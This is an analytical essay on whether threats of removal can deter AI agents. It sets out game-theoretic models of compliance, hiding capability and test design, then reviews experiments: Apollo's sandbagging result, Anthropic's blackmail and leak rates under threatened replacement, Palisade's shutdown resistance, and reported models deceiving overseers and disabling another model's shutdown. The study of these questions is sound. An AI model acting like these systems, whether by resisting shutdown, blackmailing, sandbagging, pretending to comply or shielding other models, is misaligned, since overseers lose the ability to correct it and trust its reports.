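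Lo and Zhao find the same effect among AI systems that multiply at different rates. Humans try to penalise self-serving systems by restricting their copying, but they misjudge 10% of the systems they evaluate. A penalty of 0.3 removes 30% of a system's copies. Genuine compliance slows a system's growth by 10%, while pretending to comply slows it by 15% but always deceives the evaluators. A fourth kind of system spreads outside human control, which slows its growth by 20%. The table gives each kind's growth relative to an unpenalised self-serving system. The last row applies the model's formulas to a total loss of copies, which corresponds to removal.

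| Penalty | Self-serving | Compliant | Pretending | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Self-serving systems do best below that range, and systems that pretend to comply do best above it. Removal is the heaviest possible penalty, so it favours pretence here unless humans misjudge fewer than about 5.6% of systems. Making pretence harder would also help compliant systems.

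These systems inherit their behaviour rather than choosing it to avoid a penalty, so the model describes which systems an overseer will end up with, not how any one system responds to a threat. Its lesson about false accusations still applies, because false accusations make honest compliance less rewarding whether behaviour is inherited or chosen.

Penalties that work may also have to continue indefinitely. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, humans stop restricting AI systems and then support helpful and self-serving ones alike. Helping slows growth by 5% per generation, so after 50 generations the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-serving ones has fallen to about 8% of what it was.

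### Hiding capability

An agent can also hide its abilities. Mohseni considers a case in which humans test an AI and then decide whether to halt it. They would let a weak AI continue but halt one they knew to be highly capable, because it might be misaligned. A capable AI can hide its ability at some loss to itself, but the test sometimes exposes the attempt.

Suppose a weak AI is worth 1 to humans, a capable aligned AI is also worth 1, and a capable misaligned AI is worth −3. If half of all capable AIs are misaligned, a capable AI is worth −1 on average, so humans halt any AI they recognise as capable. Continuing is worth 1 to the AI, hiding its capability reduces its payoff by 0.3, and the test exposes 20% of attempts to hide. A capable AI therefore expects at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 from hiding and 0 from performing honestly. Capable AIs hide whether or not they are aligned, and an aligned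 one has an additional reason to hide because humans would benefit if it continued.

Mohseni proves that this happens in every equilibrium without randomisation, provided that capable AIs aren't too common (at most about 56% of all AIs in this example). Catching an AI hiding its ability is then no evidence that it is misaligned. The result fits the findings on the off switch, because the AI knows whether it is aligned, which is decisive here and which humans can't observe. The result wouldn't apply to an AI that valued honesty enough to give up its place.

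Bergemann and colleagues show that tests can work despite such pretence if the overseer sets permissions well. In their example, the overseer commits in advance to how an agent's test score will determine a limit on its actions, such as a spending limit. Agents can deliberately score below their capability but not above it. They also differ in bias, which is how far their preferred action exceeds the overseer's. The overseer's preferred actions and the agents' capabilities both range from 0 to 1. If the overseer knew an agent's capability c and bias b, the best limit would be the lower of c and 1 − b.

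Suppose an agent's bias b falls with its capability c, so that b = 0.5 − 0.4c. An agent with a capability of 0.8 should then get a limit of 0.8, and one with a capability of 1 should get 0.9. The stronger agent has no reason to hide its ability, and the overseer does as well as if it knew everything about the agents. If bias rises with capability instead, with b = 0.4c − 0.1, the ideal limits are 0.78 for the weaker agent and 0.7 for the stronger one. The stronger agent would then deliberately score low on a test to get the looser limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias always rises with capability, tests are no better than setting one limit for all agents.

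This doesn't contradict Mohseni's result, because the two models differ. A high score can earn an agent more freedom in the example by Bergemann and colleagues, but it gets the agent halted in Mohseni's model. Capability also reveals bias in the example, whereas Mohseni assumes that capability and alignment are unrelated. An overseer that can only keep or remove its agent can't adjust the agent's limits this way, but it can avoid removing agents merely for high scores. Mohseni likewise recommends that a decision to halt an AI not depend on its capability alone.

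### Tests that look like the real task

An agent that knows when it is being tested can behave well in the test and do as it likes afterwards. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes erasing the agent's memory between tests and making every test look like the real task. The agent understands the procedure but can't tell which stage it has reached, so it has to behave well with the same probability each time.

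Suppose the overseer deploys the agent only if it behaves well in every test. A misaligned agent gets a payoff of 1 if it behaves badly in the real task, −1 if it behaves well there, and 0 if the overseer never deploys it. With N tests, its best plan is to behave well with probability N/(2(N + 1)) each time.

| Number of tests | Chance of good behaviour each time | Chance that the overseer deploys it |
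|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 45% | 0.08% |

An aligned agent always behaves well, so it passes every test. A misaligned agent could also pass every test by always behaving well, but then it would behave well in the real task too, and it would rather not be deployed than do that.

Chen and colleagues chose this as a worst case. The agent in the base game would rather comply than be removed, so one test is enough to make it comply. If it complies with probability g in both the test and a single real task, its expected payoff is g(1 − 0.4g), which is highest when g is 1. An agent that recognised the test would comply in the test and deviate in the real task.

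If the overseer can't commit to how it will use the results, the tests can still screen out misaligned agents, but they no longer produce the best possible behaviour from the agents it deploys. An agent with an intact memory is harder to test. The overseer can keep the agent unsure whether it is being tested by randomly varying the number of tests, but this requires sometimes deploying an agent untested. An overseer that can't commit wouldn't do this, so the tests would be useless.

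It is easy to erase the memory of a program that handles separate tasks, but doing so to a personal agent that has spent months learning about its user would destroy much of its value. Erasing memory would also undermine the strict equilibrium, which requires an agent to know about its own bad report.

Chen and colleagues show that an overseer who can make binding commitments can screen out nearly all misaligned agents, given enough tests, even if the agents get imperfect clues about whether they are being tested. How good those clues are for real systems is an open question, but Bergemann and colleagues cite work in which leading models distinguished tests from real use with accuracy well above chance.

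The same idea might reduce resistance, although Chen and colleagues don't study this. Suppose the overseer commits to making one in seven removals a drill. In a drill, the overseer keeps an agent that accepts removal and gives it a clean record, but removes an agent that resists. The agent from the earlier example, whose resistance succeeds half the time and lowers its payoff by 1, now expects about 0.48 from accepting removal and 0.45 from resisting, so it accepts. The threat of removal is still strong enough to make it comply. But if the agent can recognise the drills, it will accept removal in those and resist real removals.

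## Do present AI systems respond to the threat of removal?

The agent in the base game loses all its later payoffs when the overseer removes it. What a real AI system would lose is much less clear, and depends partly on what the overseer does to it.

### What an AI system could lose

People use "shutdown" for several events, which differ in what happens to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

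| Event | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a run | One conversation or task | Other runs of the same model |
| Withdrawing a model | All use of the model | The weights, from which the developer can start it again |
| Deleting the weights | Any possibility of running the model | Records, and perhaps a similar successor |

An agent whose only goal is to finish one task loses something if its run ends before the task is done, but nothing if the developer withdraws the model a week later. If an agent instead wants a certain outcome and doesn't care who brings it about, being replaced is a loss only to the extent that its successor is worse at achieving that outcome.

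Suppose the payoffs in the base game measure progress towards such an outcome, so that the agent achieves 1 per period by deviating and 0.6 by complying. After its removal, its successors achieve r per period. The agent's loss from removal is then (0.6 − r)/0.19 instead of 3.16. The threat works only if this loss is at least 1.11, so it fails if r is above about 0.39.

Removal is usually expected to be a loss to an AI agent because the agent has to be running to achieve anything. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a fear of death, Russell's machine works out that it will fail to deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more general claim, known as instrumental convergence, that a few intermediate aims, including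 self-preservation, help with a wide range of final goals. Both arguments are usually used to warn that agents may resist shutdown, but they also explain why an agent would have something to lose from removal, which the threat needs in order to work.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out a gap in this reasoning, which is that staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. If an agent gains 2 by finishing its task but loses 3 by defying a person who wants it to stop, it will stop. Whether it resists therefore depends on what its goals are and how much each counts, which the general argument doesn't specify. The argument also gives Russell's machine no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

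An aversion to being stopped can also come from an objective that doesn't include survival. Conitzer cites game-playing agents that researchers trained to seek novelty. The agents avoided dying even in games where death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar.

### Designs that take the loss away

Some researchers want to build agents that have no reason to avoid shutdown. If they succeed, the threat of removal will stop working too.

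Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorem about shutdown buttons discussed earlier, proposes agents with no preference about how long they run. By his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. His agents may prefer some courses of action to others of the same length, but not to any of a different length, however good or bad either is. Under some further conditions, such an agent chooses based on what it could achieve in each possible length of time and ignores how its actions affect how long it will run.

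In the base game, this agent would always deviate. Whether its life lasts two periods, ten or a hundred, it gets more by deviating than by complying, and it gives no weight to the fact that deviating makes a short life more likely. For the same reason, it won't give up anything to resist removal. Thornley intends the design as a fallback in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals, and it would work as one here, since the overseer could always remove the agent. But the overseer would need some other way to get good conduct.

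Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents this way, by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing courses of the same length, and report that it worked. Thornley argues that such agents could also be useful. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the technical solutions developed so far impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss in performance.

Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its operators block its access to the off switch until it has done some useful work. Under an ordinary rule, where bad reports lead to removal, this agent would deviate, because deviating gets it removed after two periods on average and complying only after ten.

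The overseer would have to remove the agent after a good report instead. With the example values, a complying agent would wait about 1.1 periods on average for removal, and a deviating agent would wait two. But this brings back the problem of commitment, because an overseer whose agent works well would rather keep it than lose 0.1 by replacing it. If the agent expects the overseer to break its promise of removal, it has no reason to work.

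Goldstein and Robinson think the main advantage is that the agent will shut itself down if it acquires a certain dangerous ability, provided the obstacle to shutdown is one that only an agent with that ability could overcome. Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that the agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the result would only be a shutdown, after which people could start again with another agent.

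The reply works for harmless manipulation, but misbehaving badly may be an agent's quickest way to get switched off. Conitzer raises more extreme possibilities, such as an AI that, to be sure of its own shutdown, destroys everything around it or first creates other powerful systems. Goldstein and Robinson themselves note that an agent seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off.

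In Conitzer's own version, the agent's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work. The agent operates inside two enclosures. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the agent reach an off switch. An agent without such abilities can't reach the switch, so it does the useful work instead.

He has several doubts about the idea. After a shutdown, the operators might strengthen the inner enclosure and restart the agent, and if they did this often enough, the safeguard would become pointless. People might also come to depend on an agent that eventually reaches the switch. And a model that has learned to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary objective, however clearly its instructions ranked the two.

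### Agents that can return under a new name

Removal is also a small loss if the agent can soon come back. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies software agents that sell services in open online markets, including blockchain-based ones. In these markets, an operator can abandon a badly rated agent's identity and register a new one.

In the model, an agent gets more business if it has a good average rating backed by a long record. Each period, it can work honestly for a fee or take some of the money customers have entrusted to it. If it takes the money, it must either continue with a damaged reputation or start again under a new identity.

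A simplified example shows how this affects the threat. An established agent handles 100 a period and earns 5 in fees. It can steal 20 once, but it must then spend 5 on a new identity and earns nothing for n periods while its business recovers. With δ = 0.9, honest work is worth 50 in total, and stealing once is worth 15 + 45 × 0.9ⁿ. The last column shows the same agent with ten times as much business.

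| Periods until the business recovers | Stealing once, if honest work is worth 50 | Stealing once, if honest work is worth 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 600 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 523 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 461 |

If recovery takes three periods, the smaller agent stays honest and the larger one steals. Fees and the possible theft are both ten times larger for the larger agent, but a new identity still costs only 5. Gatta and colleagues emphasise that a good reputation gives the agent both more future income to protect and more money to steal.

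They suggest that agents put down a deposit, which they forfeit if they cheat. If only the current period mattered, and honest work took no effort, cheating would pay at least as well as honesty when

(θ − f − s(1 − a))v ≥ R,

where v is the amount the agent handles, θ the share it can take, f the fee, s the deposit as a share of v, a the cost of tying up each unit of the deposit, and R the cost of a new identity. With a = 0.02, the smaller agent would need a deposit of more than about 10% of its business. Reputation does part of the work, so if recovery takes one period, a deposit of about 6% is enough. But a deposit also makes honest work less profitable.

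An overseer that runs an agent on its own computers can prevent it from returning under another name. A customer in an open market often can't, and may hire the same AI system from the same operator a week after dismissing it. The loss from dismissal in this model also falls on whoever collects the fees. If that is the operator, the threat gives the operator a reason to satisfy the customer, and the operator then has to get the agent to behave accordingly.

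### Do models respond to consequences at all?

To test deterrence, researchers have to make removal depend on the agent's conduct, then compare its conduct with and without that rule. The test would be more convincing if they also varied how often the overseer notices deviations, since the threat should weaken when fewer deviations lead to bad reports. Resistance is easier to test, because researchers only have to announce that they will remove the agent and see whether it tries to stop them.

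Deterrence theory also assumes that an agent's choices change when its payoffs change. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play three standard games about trust, fairness and cooperation. It played fifty sessions of eighteen scenarios, with six sets of payoffs for each game. The model was very cooperative, and its estimated aversion to being better off than the other player was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. But they report that its choices hardly changed with the payoffs, and that other leading models showed similar patterns.

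Telling GPT-4o to be selfish changed its average behaviour slightly but did not make it sensitive to payoffs. Further training on a few hundred examples had a larger effect, and produced agents whose choices matched their beliefs about the other player. Nobody threatened the model in these experiments, so they don't test deterrence or resistance. They do suggest that some models would ignore a removal rule because they don't weigh payoffs. Training a model to pursue payoffs more consistently may make it easier to deter, but also easier to tempt.

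Meincke and co-authors (2025) tested the popular belief that language models give better answers when users threaten them. On two sets of difficult questions, threats and offers of a tip generally had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose on some individual questions and fell on others, but it was hard to predict which.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a threat improves conduct, but it provides little evidence about the removal game. A model that is already doing its best can't answer more questions correctly, however much it stands to lose. The threat can only matter where the model would otherwise have deviated, and a model has little to gain by answering a difficult exam question badly.

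There is some evidence that a stated consequence can change what a model does, though not in the way an overseer would want. In experiments that the research organisation Apollo Research published in 2024, several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on arithmetic tests after reading that high scores would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic ability. The consequence depended on the model's conduct, as in a test of deterrence, but it discouraged good work, and the models stood to lose a skill rather than be shut down or replaced. The result is therefore mainly evidence about whether models hide their abilities, but it also suggests that at least some models can take an announced rule into account when they choose how to perform.

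### Blackmail under threat of replacement

The best-known experiments on threatened models test whether the models resist removal. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model harms the organisation it works for to avoid replacement or achieve its goal. Each of 16 models from several developers played Alex, an agent that handles email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to have Alex wiped and replaced that day.

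The researchers separately varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether it had a goal, promoting American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. In a second scenario, Alex faced no threat but could leak confidential documents to a rival company that claimed to share Alex's goal. The table shows how often eight of the models blackmailed the executive or leaked the documents, in 100 samples per condition.

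| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaks: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |

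No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, so the models were reacting to what they read about their situation. The second column is the most relevant to whether removal is a loss, because the emails in that version said the new system had exactly the same priorities as the old one and would only perform better. An agent that cared about its goal, but not about who pursued it, would have lost nothing by being replaced. GPT-4.1 behaved much like such an agent, but Claude Opus 4 did not.

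In their written reasoning, some models argued that they had served the company well, so their shutdown must be bad for it. Some didn't believe that the new system had the same priorities, and some said outright that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects that the behaviour came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

None of this shows that a threat of removal makes a model behave well. Alex was going to be replaced however well it handled the email. To test deterrence, the researchers could have added a version in which the executive offered to keep Alex if it did its job properly, and compared its work with and without the offer.

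The percentages are also weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in practice. Anthropic repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two of its own models misbehave, and removed most of the harmless options. It admits that presenting the affair and the replacement so close together may have prompted the models to use all the information in the scenario. When it published the study, it knew of no case of such behaviour outside tests like these.

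Another possible explanation is that the models recognised the scenario as a test and played along. In 500 samples, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. The model wrote that it was in a test in 64.8% of the samples, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It wrote that the situation was real in 21.4%, and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. If it had only been playing along, one would expect more blackmail when it wrote that it was in a test. But Anthropic points out that what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour. A model inclined towards blackmail might also be more inclined to treat the story as real.

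According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers later blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The Next Web adds that, on one reading, the model was continuing a familiar story about a cornered machine. The harm would be the same if a deployed model did this, but the explanation matters for the removal game. The threat can work only if the agent places a value on staying that affects its everyday choices, and a pattern learned from stories might appear only when the situation resembles the story.

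The results for newer models are very different. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. It attributes this to changes in its safety training. The scenario was well known by then, so this result alone doesn't show how the models would behave in an unfamiliar one.

A perfect score also doesn't show what the training changed. The model may have learned not to blackmail people but still choose its ordinary behavior to avoid being replaced, or it may have learned not to mind replacement, in which case the threat would no longer motivate it.

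### Shutdown in the middle of a task

A second group of experiments uses a much less dramatic situation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

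Here, shutdown would have ended the models' run but not deleted their weights. The models could not avert it by behaving well, so this experiment, too, tests resistance to shutdown. Their behavior depended heavily on their instructions.

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to comply | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
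| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Compliance takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in Palisade's set-up to two conflicting instructions in the prompt. The team examined the model's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, so it followed the wrong instruction. When the team made clear that shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

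In the same follow-up, three leading models also stopped resisting when the team told them they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If they had been trying to preserve themselves, this should have made them resist more. Claude Opus 4 did almost the reverse in Anthropic's scenario after similar news. But the two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the three models received the reason in a clear request to shut down, while Claude came across it in other people's emails.

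Palisade did not claim that the models had a general drive to survive. A model might avoid shutdown only to finish its current task, without any further goal of staying in operation. Its position would resemble that of the agent with a known retirement date, which has less to lose as that date approaches. An overseer might discipline such a model by threatening to stop its current task, but not by threatening to withdraw it next month.

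*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the evidence is too weak to support predictions of catastrophe, because the models did no significant harm, the evidence comes from a single study of a single task, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. But Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance only when the models had been told to comply. Without that instruction, two other models resisted about nine times in ten, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a model will let itself be stopped.

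More recent work suggests that models may also resist the removal of other models. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. The researchers say that all seven acted to preserve the other model, and that their behaviour included deception and disabling the shutdown.

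This is resistance too, but self-preservation doesn't directly explain it. If the result holds outside the experiment, it is a problem for any overseer that uses one model to report on another. The reviewing model might withhold a bad report because of what the report would lead to. In the base game, this would lower q0, the chance that a deviation leads to a bad report, and so weaken the threat even for an agent that places a high value on staying.

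### Keeping the weights

Anthropic has responded to such findings partly by making retirement less final. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly within the company from then on, for at least as long as it exists. Before this, the company might eventually have deleted a model it had withdrawn.

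Anthropic gives four reasons for reducing the downsides of retiring its models. Some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

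Anthropic also interviews models about their development and use when it retires them, and records any preferences they have about future models, but doesn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial of the procedure, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its own retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. These interviews don't show whether the threat of retirement would change a model's behavior, or what a model would do if it could prevent its retirement.

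If a model does value the preservation of its weights, Anthropic's promise to preserve them makes removal a smaller loss. This weakens both the motive to resist removal and the motive to comply in order to avoid it, as a parting payment does. But unlike a parting payment, which goes only to an agent that accepts removal, Anthropic's promise contains no exception for models that resist.

In the earlier example, a parting payment worth between about 0.76 and 3.89 worked for the agent that complies but resists removal. An unconditional promise of preservation can also work, but the preservation has to be worth between about 2.2 and 3.89, a narrower range. Anthropic's announcement reports no test of whether models resist less when they know about the promise.

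Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired the model on 5 January 2026, the first of its models to go through the full retirement process. The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not shut Opus 3 down entirely, partly because it was so popular. Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models, so it may keep a later Claude model's weights but never run the model again.
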